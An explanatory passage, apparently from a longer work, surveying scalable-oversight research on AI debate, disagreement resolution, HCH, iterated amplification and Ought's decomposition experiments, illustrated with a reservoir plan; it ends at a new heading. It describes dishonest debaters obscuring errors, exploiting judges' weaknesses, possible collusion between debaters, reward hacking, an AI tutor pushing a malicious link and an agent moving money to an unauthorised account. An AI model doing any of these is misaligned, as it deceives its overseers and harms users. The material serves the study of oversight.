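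People may also have more trouble noticing what an AI leaves out than what it wrongly reports. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 51 percent of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40 percent of those in which it missed something that was.

Omissions are easier to find with a list of what should be there. In the Nairobi clinics, the developers gave the AI examples showing that a record without vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, should trigger a red warning. They had to be more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because acting fully on those warnings would have required the clinics to change how they recorded histories too drastically.

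The official could use the same approach. Before reading any critiques, she could list what a safe plan must cover, including the hospital, the failure of the upstream gauges and a storm from the east. She could then have the assistant quote the passage that deals with each. If it finds nothing about the gauges, she can ask the engineers about that gap. The list will only be as good as her knowledge of what can go wrong, though the assistant could suggest additions from records of past dam failures.

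## Arguing both sides before a human judge

When a critic attacks the reservoir plan, nobody defends it. If the critic wrongly says a spillway is too small, the official has to find the mistake herself. In a debate, a second AI system defends the plan and tries to show her where the criticism fails.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), mainly to train AI systems on tasks that people can't evaluate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about later work, gives a long report on public policy or scientific experiments as an example.

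### How a debate works

The original proposal has four steps:

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, read a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements to a judge, and each can respond to what the other has written.
3. When they reach a set number of statements, the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so training teaches both of them to win.

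Experiments with human judges usually leave out the reward and test only whether people reach the right verdict. Most also assign the answers, so one debater must always defend a false one. The arrangements vary so much that Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, warns that people in AI safety may mean several things by "debate".

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about 1970s American policy on supersonic airliners. One debater had to argue that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. Its opponent had to argue that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unviable.

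The debater arguing for the ban pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, and to a 1973 rule that kept it off profitable routes across the country. Its opponent wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." After one round, the dispute had narrowed from government policy to whether Concorde was a working airliner. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle that immediately, but one who has never heard of it has no way to choose between two confident accounts. That judge is in much the same position as the people who read ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim about a baseball manager.

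### Why one narrow point might be enough

Suppose the case for the reservoir plan rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for five levels. At the bottom are 100,000 facts, such as gauge readings, which are too many for the official to check. In a debate, the AI attacking the plan picks out one of the first ten claims as false. The defender gives the ten claims that support it, and the attacker picks again. After five choices, the dispute is down to one reading, which the official can look up.

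If the reading is wrong, and every claim needed all ten claims below it, the case for the plan fails. If the reading is right, the attacker loses. The official then also learns something about the other 99,999 facts, because the attacker could have chosen any of them and would have picked a false one if it knew of any. Irving and colleagues hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because someone defending a false conclusion has to defend everything that supports it, while the opponent only has to find one flaw.

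One argument for debate is an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a proof from one AI can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether some set of true-or-false values meets all the conditions in a 3-SAT problem. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. It includes working out who would win certain board games from a given position. A proof that White wins might have to cover every reply Black could make, which might make it far too long to read. But if two perfect players play the game out, the judge only has to see who wins.

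The theory assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which real debaters don't, and that the judge gets the final point right. In the first test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program, not a person, and it had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. It was still unknown whether people would be good enough judges.

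### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Early tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who had read a QuALITY story wrote one argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole story did no better with these arguments than without them. A follow-up the same year added a round of counterarguments, which didn't help either. However, passages that people had picked out of the story did make judges more accurate in the original experiment. The fact-checkers who saw quotations without a verdict seem to have benefited in the same way.

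Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters were people who could read the whole story and quote from it, while the judges saw only the quoted passages. In the comparison condition, consultancy, one person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge asked questions. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after a consultancy.

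Michael and colleagues traced 46 percent of the errors in debates to a poor performance by the honest debater, and 52 percent of the errors in consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill in arguing should therefore make debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had only the question. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This matters because rewarding debaters for winning will make them more persuasive.

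In both successful experiments, though, the judges' main handicap was that they couldn't read the story, and the debaters could quote the parts the judges needed. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with and without this handicap. Their judges were AI models, so the results may not carry over to people. Debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, it offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters. The official is closer to the second situation, because she can open any page of the plan but can't judge what it says.

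### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate can correct the opinions people bring to a decision. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, the gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs but 4.7 points for sceptics, who had more to correct.

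Carro and colleagues followed this up in October 2026 with 507 people in five experimental conditions. They chose ten subjects that most people know little about, including quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and the mirror-image molecules that might one day make "mirror life" possible. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants gave their general beliefs about the subject, chose between two specific statements, and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

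They also balanced the sample so that about half the participants in each condition began with the wrong general belief. This let them count how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled.

Three of the conditions began with the same kind of debate. In two of them, participants gave an answer before discussing the debate. The table shows those answers, along with the results for consultancy.

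| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

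The headline result, a rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in one group, is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), but it probably overstates the size of the effect. That group happened to start well below the others, and the rises in the other two groups were not significant on their own. Across all three groups, 157 of the 324 people were right before the debate and 190 were right after it, a gain of about ten percentage points. This smaller gain is based on more than three times as many people, of whom 58 moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it.

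Debate seems to help people more often than it misleads them, even when they start with the wrong idea. But they ended up right less than 60 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. In the debate-only group, people who began with the wrong general belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent correct, so most of them were still wrong at the end.

The debaters also had to make every argument fit a broader position, which may have made the false side easier to reject. On the supersonic question, for example, the debater on the false side had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues added the rule because Claude's training to be truthful might otherwise have led both debaters to say much the same thing in different words. An AI trying to deceive the official would choose a lie that was easier to defend.

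### What the comparison with consultancy shows

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 percent, more than debate did, while their accuracy fell slightly to 48.8 percent. Someone who believed everything the consultant wrote would have scored about 50 percent, because it argued for each statement in turn. People evidently couldn't tell when the consultant was defending a false statement, even though they could question it.

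Consultancy is therefore an easy standard to beat. Researchers use it because it resembles training on human approval, where a single AI argues for an answer and a person rates the argument. But people who consult an AI normally get its best answer, which is right much more often than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement about 85 percent of the time before reading any debate. The participants would have done far better by copying its answers than they did by judging debates.

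That isn't a fatal objection, because debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows whether the AI is reliable or honest. But it does show how much of what the debaters knew failed to reach the judges. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions were difficult because the subject matter was unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning, and that no specialists checked the statements. Like the tests with hidden stories, the experiment therefore reveals little about arguments that people can't follow.

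The study also offers no real support for Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to other questions about the same subject. In one condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say what kind of flight had crashed in 2000. People in this condition were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction). Their score was close to that of people who answered the question they had read about, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, which is too wide to establish that the two are the same.

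### Several judges instead of one

The best results came from combining people's answers. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same question. The majority answer was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to the more confident judges' votes raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

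Nobody actually voted, and most of the advantage over a single judge can be explained by arithmetic. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 64.8 percent of the time. More judges would help further, but only if their mistakes were mostly independent, because a larger group whose members are all fooled by the same misleading argument will be wrong more consistently.

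Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed it online for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. People who discussed it with two AI systems, one defending each answer, went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance. A river authority with three officials available would do better to have them judge the debate separately and then vote.

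The officials' confidence would also be somewhat useful. In the debate-only and discussion conditions, 61.3 percent of participants were right overall, compared with 75.0 percent of those who said they were at least 85 percent sure. Even these confident participants were right less often than they expected. An authority could get a second opinion when an official is unsure, but it shouldn't skip one just because the official is confident.

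### AI systems as judges

Training on debates would take an enormous number of verdicts, and an AI judge is much cheaper than a person, so Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models, which they considered weaker than the debaters. When the models judged without instructions about what to believe, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

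The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already and had little to gain. The researchers also told models to adopt a right or wrong belief about the subject. Debate then made some models more accurate, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it started with a wrong belief. But the researchers told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some of these results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

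In panels of AI judges made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outvoted after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When these panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

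Despite these results, training with AI judges has had some success. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI's ratings. They also cite work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), whose debaters became better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters could learn to exploit human judges' weaknesses too, including a liking for confident rhetoric.

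### Arguments too tangled to refute

The case for debate assumed that an honest debater can find the false claim in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) explained in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* why this assumption may fail. In debates between people, they found that someone defending a wrong answer could give an argument so complicated that the opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

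Suppose the AI defending an unsafe reservoir plan presents 200 flow calculations that together imply the town will stay dry. One of them is wrong. The defender can't identify the error because it only searched for plausible steps that led to the conclusion it needed. Its opponent has run its own simulation, which predicts with near certainty that the town will flood. But the official can only check one or two calculations, and if the opponent has to guess which one is wrong, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. She checks the calculation it names, finds nothing wrong, and accepts the plan.

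In a debate over a plan this complicated, it is easier to lie than to refute the lie. The opponent can't help the judge by saying only that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a good argument. The judge also can't refuse to consider long arguments, because the honest case for the plan may be just as long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims that together support it. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach a question simple enough for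 a person to judge.

In the example, the estimator might give each of the 200 calculations a 99.5 percent chance of being right. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37 percent. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the mistake. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do reliably because it can't locate the mistake either.

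Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this way without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof needs several assumptions, though, and they are demanding:

- The true answer must have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.
- The dishonest debater must not be so much more capable that it can find errors in the estimates that the estimator could not have avoided.
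- The person must judge the simple questions at the end correctly, or at least reliably enough.

Stability is the hardest of these to assess. An honest prover whose case depends on 200 correct calculations could get the same 37 percent as a dishonest one, and would lose. It would need a different kind of argument, perhaps one that combines a simulation, a scale model and records of three similar storms, so that a small doubt about any one of them makes little difference. Some true conclusions may have no such argument. For instance, a long mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails.

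The assumption about the person isn't safe either. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic mistakes. For example, a debater that knows the official always misreads one type of gauge would steer every debate towards that gauge. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a varied jury might reduce the risk, since its members are less likely to share a weakness.

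### Letting the AI systems resolve their disagreement

If people can't judge a debate between two experts, it may be better to have the experts work out which of them is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), drawing on methods human mediators use.

Two AI systems answer a question independently, and the procedure starts only if they disagree. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step of reasoning that the disagreement depends on. It then reconsiders how likely each answer is to be right, and keeps its answer or switches to the other. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding.

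Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult questions from GPQA and two other collections. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two systems had initially answered correctly. The judges were small AI models, not people.

| How the answer was reached | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent cases | 57.0% |
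| Judge after the systems tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The more accurate of the two systems, alone | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two systems' answers. It also did worse than letting each system make its case without hearing the other, so the rebuttals seem to have confused the judges more than they helped.

Resolving the disagreement worked better, but the judges contributed almost nothing to the improvement. The systems reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy was therefore nearly the same as the share of questions on which the two systems settled on the correct answer. Anyone who knew which system was more accurate could have done slightly better by using that system's original answers.

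The mathematics in the paper makes the trade-off clear. Let *T* be the share of disagreements that end with both systems holding the true answer, *F* the share that end with both holding the false one, and *D* the share that remain unresolved. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the systems still disagree. If the judge accepts whatever the systems agree on, then the judge's accuracy is

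*T* + *qD*

In a debate, nobody changes sides, so accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both cases, resolving the disagreement is better whenever *T* / (*T* + *F*) is greater than *q*, meaning that when the systems agree, they are right more often than the judge would have been after a debate. If the judge is guessing, the systems need to be right more than half the time when they agree.

When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three collections, the judges scored only about 38 percent, while judges who read the systems' independent cases scored about 57 percent. The two systems must usually have talked each other into the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues also found that the advantage over debate disappeared with more capable judges, who apparently found the arguments useful.

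A more basic limitation is that the method assumes both systems are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues argue that dishonest systems would defeat debate as well. They may be right, but a debater at least has a reason to expose its opponent's lies, while two systems meant to reach agreement do not. If both planners have the same blind spot about insured property, they will agree, and the official will not learn that there was an issue to discuss.

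The search for a crux could still be useful if the systems had to show her the crux before they resolved it. She might learn, for instance, that they first disagreed about whether the upstream gauges would keep working in a storm. She knows something about that and could overrule them.

### Whether the debaters remain opponents

Debate can only work if the two AI systems really compete. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, even when people think they have set the agents against each other. Two copies of the reservoir planner might argue vigorously about minor details while neither mentioned the flaw that mattered.

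Irving, who co-invented debate and is now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, spoke with Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published on the website LessWrong, records their conversation. They began by listing beliefs on which they expected to differ, and each raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of anything close to them, and Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed how Resolution's work is supposed to help, followed by an in-depth discussion of scalable oversight.

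The experiments with human judges have little bearing on Yudkowsky's worry. Carro and colleagues told each copy of Claude which answer to defend, so their results show how well people judge when the two sides oppose each other as instructed. Testing whether more capable systems would still oppose each other when they could gain by colluding would require a different experiment, in which the debaters had both a reason and an opportunity to hide the same flaw from the judge.

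## Splitting a question into parts people can judge

In a debate, the official follows one disputed claim until it is simple enough to check, and never looks at most of the case for the plan. Another approach, which researchers call decomposition, is to have people check every part. Each person judges one small piece, and their answers combine into a verdict on the whole. The idea that people can do hard thinking in small, separate pieces is called factored cognition.

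### Humans Consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, described an extreme version in 2016. Suppose the official has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had an hour to think and the same machine to consult. In effect, she can ask copies of herself, who can ask further copies, and so on until a copy gets a question easy enough to answer alone. Christiano called this recursive procedure HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

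For the reservoir plan, part of the tree of questions might look like this:

- Should the authority approve the plan?
  - Will the plan keep the town dry?
    - How much water reaches the town on the worst night of a storm from the east?
      - How much does the northern dam release that night?
      - How much does the southern dam release that night?
    - How much water can the river carry through the town?
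  - Will the plan store enough water for the dry season?
  - Will the plan still work if the upstream gauges fail?

Each copy sees very little:

| Question | What the person sees | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Northern dam's release | Page 812 | 420 cubic metres a second |
| Southern dam's release | Page 2,340 | 380 cubic metres a second |
| Water reaching the town | The two releases | 800 cubic metres a second |
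| What the river can carry | A survey of the riverbed | 650 cubic metres a second |
| Will the town stay dry? | The figures 800 and 650 | No |
| Should the authority approve? | The answers about the town, storage and gauges | No |

The official never sees page 812, and the copy who reads it doesn't know why anyone wants the figure. Together they find a flood risk by combining information from two pages more than 1,500 pages apart. Nobody in the tree understands the whole plan, so if HCH works, it lets people reach a sound verdict on a case too large for any one of them to follow. The official still has to trust answers she hasn't checked, but they come from people who think the way she does.

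Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody could carry it out literally. Even if people could be copied, a tree the size of the debate example's five-level case for the plan would need more than 100,000 copies of the official.

### Training assistants to replace the copies

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, replace the copies with an AI assistant that improves as training goes on. They call the method iterated amplification. Four processes run side by side:

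1. A person takes a question and breaks it into subquestions. The current assistant answers these, and the person combines the answers. The researchers record every choice the person makes.
2. They train a second model to imitate those choices, meaning which subquestions the person asks and how she combines the answers.
3. The imitator and the assistant answer many more questions in the same way, without the person.
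4. The researchers train the assistant to give the resulting answers directly, without subquestions.

At first, the assistant's answers are random, so the person can answer only the questions she could answer alone. The assistant learns to copy her answers. If it can then read a release figure from a page, she can use it to work out how much water reaches the town. Once it can answer that question directly, she can ask it about entire storms. At each stage, the person and the assistant together do slightly better than the assistant alone, so the assistant can improve by learning from their joint answers.

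Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to others about construction, maintenance and disruption, and eventually to how much weight to give distant costs compared with immediate ones. The assistant is supposed to learn that value judgement from how people combine the answers.

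The finished assistant doesn't have to use the tree. It may solve a problem in a completely different way, which makes it more efficient but leaves the official with no record of subquestions to inspect when it tells her the plan is safe.

A related method, recursive reward modelling, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of training an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people too long, so developers first train simpler assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People use this help to rate the novels, and the novel-writing AI learns from their ratings. Once trained, that AI might help people evaluate harder work.

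The paper warns that the list of things to evaluate must be complete. If nobody assesses one aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction. The paper also leaves open whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger mistakes in the next.

### The assumption behind these methods

All of this assumes that hard judgements break into parts that people can settle by thinking about each one briefly and separately. Iterated amplification can start from a weaker assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of the assistant does at least slightly better than one copy alone. But if coordinating copies stops helping at some level of difficulty, the training stops making progress there too.

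Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often achieve things no individual could. They expect assistants to be easier to coordinate than employees, because assistants can work one after another, don't have to be efficient, and have no office politics or conflicting interests. The last advantage holds only if training has given the assistants no aims of their own, which is one of the things people want oversight to check. Organisations also have staff who stay for decades and talk to one another, so their success is weaker evidence for a system in which everyone starts afresh.

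Another argument is that people already think in pieces. Someone who works on a problem for ten years does so an hour at a time and chooses each question in light of the answers so far, as a person in HCH can. But she carries over more from one hour to the next than a person in HCH does. After ten years on the river, an engineer may have a feel for it that she couldn't write down, and a copy of her who gets only a written question would lack it.

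Some conclusions also depend on seeing everything together. If forty people each judge one reservoir, they may all accept a slight shortage of spare capacity that is dangerous across the whole system. HCH can catch this only if somebody thinks to ask about the total. In the tree above, the flood was discovered only because one copy asked about a storm from the east. If she hadn't, the verdict could have been wrong even with every answer in the tree correct.

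Other parts will remain matters of judgement however finely people split the question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI is scheming. Experts may disagree, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. According to the paper, splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

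Christiano and colleagues tested their training loop on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A program, not a person, split each problem by a fixed rule. The assistant learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The training loop can therefore work when a good way of splitting the problem is already known, but the experiments didn't test whether people can find one for a reservoir plan.

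### Ought's experiments

The research group Ought tested the human side of amplification, debate and related methods, without any machine learning. According to Owain Evans, one of the researchers, the aim was to learn whether these methods are viable.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. A staff member read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. They then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by a short quotation. Someone else who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

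The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the procedure rejected the main claim.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
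|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judging the steps separately caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected most of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time.

Even this modest result depended on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. People's estimates for the same step varied so widely that the verdict depended on how Ought combined them. The figures in the last row come from taking almost the lowest estimate for each step and rejecting the claim if that estimate fell below 23 percent, so one very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. With the median estimate and a cutoff of 75 percent, accuracy was 55 percent. The experiment also didn't establish that arguments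 with subclaims work better than quotations alone, and some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

Ought examined the mistakes closely. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which a judge could easily take literally, but he meant they were immature adults. His review had clues throughout, including a mention that one activist was a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear.

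Another false claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that Ebert was excited about its spread, but he was excited about its artistic approach to history, not its politics. Judges did not notice that no subclaim connected his excitement to the film's politics, and the person arguing against the claim could not point this out because they could only quote the review. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims that Ought examined.

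Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread across too many sentences. One paragraph's description of a film's scenes clearly showed that Ebert liked it, though no single sentence said much about its quality. Judging such a claim requires reading the whole passage, and this was a problem even in a review of about a page. Ought expected larger trees to help but had not tested them.

### How small mistakes add up

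Suppose the case for the reservoir plan has 20 independent parts, and a judge is right about each one 95 percent of the time. The chance that the judge is right about all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of getting them all right, the judge would need to be right about each part 99.7 percent of the time.

How errors on individual parts affect the verdict depends on how the parts combine. If one rejected part is enough to reject the plan, as in Ought's experiment, a safe plan with 20 sound parts passes only 36 percent of the time. An unsafe plan with one bad part passes only if the judges miss that part and approve the other 19, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2 percent. As Zhang and colleagues observe, each additional check makes both true and false claims more likely to be rejected. In Ought's best result, false rejections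 were also more common than false acceptances, partly because Ought chose settings that kept false acceptances rare.

The obvious remedy is to have several people judge each part. One could take a majority vote, or keep asking new people until one answer is ahead by *k* votes. If each person is right with probability *p*, the second method gives the right answer with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

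For 20 yes-or-no parts and judges who are right 95 percent of the time, the results are as follows:

| How people judge each part | Average number of judgements | Chance that all 20 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 36% |
| Majority of three | 60 | 86% |
| Majority of five | 100 | 98% |
| Until one answer leads by two | 44 | 95% |
| Until one answer leads by three | 67 | 99.7% |

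Asking people until one answer leads by two takes far fewer judgements than voting, because extra judgements are needed only where people disagree. It also works for very long chains of steps. With equally good judges, a lead of six would give a 98 percent chance of getting all of a million parts right.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method with AI systems instead of people. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned one move. The system repeated each step until one answer led by three votes, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

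This shows that decomposition can work despite the risk of compounding errors, but the puzzle was unusually well suited to it. The researchers supplied the strategy, the steps were obvious, and each step had one right answer. The researchers also had to assume that the right answer to each step was more likely than any wrong one.

The method also requires mistakes to be mostly independent. Suppose each part of the reservoir plan has a 5 percent chance of containing a trap that fools everyone, and people judge everything else perfectly. Each judge is still right 95 percent of the time, but the chance of getting all 20 parts right stays at 36 percent however many people the authority asks. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than expected. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were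 often signs of confusion.

This problem was worse for Ought's judges. Their average estimates for most steps were above 50 percent, even when the claim was false.

Rechecking also takes expensive human time. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published AI research, divides the grading of each attempt into hundreds of items. In early trials, expert graders took tens of hours per attempt. Repeating each judgment until one answer leads by two votes would more than double that time, so an authority might do this only for the parts that matter most.

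### When the AI does the splitting

More recently, Xu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the subtask method that Shi and colleagues used. GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, sent about a fifth of them to a person and combined the answers. On the 122 questions where the model had initially been least confident, groups of people who helped in this way got 29.5 percent right, compared with 35.2 percent for people working alone and 37.7 percent for the model alone.

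The method did better on questions that require several separate facts, such as which politician joined a certain council in the same year as two other events. People could look up each fact, and accuracy on 20 such questions rose from 45 to 55 percent. On 12 difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 8 percent. Many of these required people to consider several kinds of chemical evidence together, and sometimes the model gave confident but wrong answers to every subtask without any human input.

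The worst results were on 17 questions about whether an AI had behaved suspiciously. People working alone got nine right, and people given subtasks got none. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments and answered them all itself.

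These 17 questions account for the whole shortfall compared with people working alone. On the other 105, people with subtasks got 36 right and people working alone got 34. The numbers are too small to say much about each kind of question, but the failure on suspicious behaviour clearly happened because nobody asked the person who read the gardening conversation about the link, which she might have noticed.

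Ought's experiment and this one therefore tested different parts of Christiano's idea. Ought's staff, who had read the whole review, wrote the arguments, and strangers judged the steps. Xu and colleagues had a model split the question and give the final answer, and had people fill in the gaps. Neither experiment had people build the tree themselves for a question that nobody involved could already answer, which HCH requires.

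Missing questions may be partly fixable. Shi and colleagues adapted the method so that the model explained why each subtask mattered to the original question and the person could review the final answer, but people still caught fewer of the AI's errors than they did alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one AI propose the parts and another criticise the list for what it leaves out. That might well have caught the gardening mistake. It would be less dependable for the reservoir plan, because AI critics have particular trouble noticing omissions, and the official may not know that a question about storms from the east is missing either.

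## Questioning an argument too long to check whole

Checking every part of the reservoir plan, as decomposition requires, may take more people than the river authority has, and debate needs a second AI system that really tries to find fault. If the official has only one AI system and two weeks, she could instead question the system about randomly chosen parts of the plan. She would never see most of the argument, but under the right conditions she could still put a limit on her risk of accepting a false conclusion, which is the harder kind of help that Critch and Krueger had in mind.

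### Random questions

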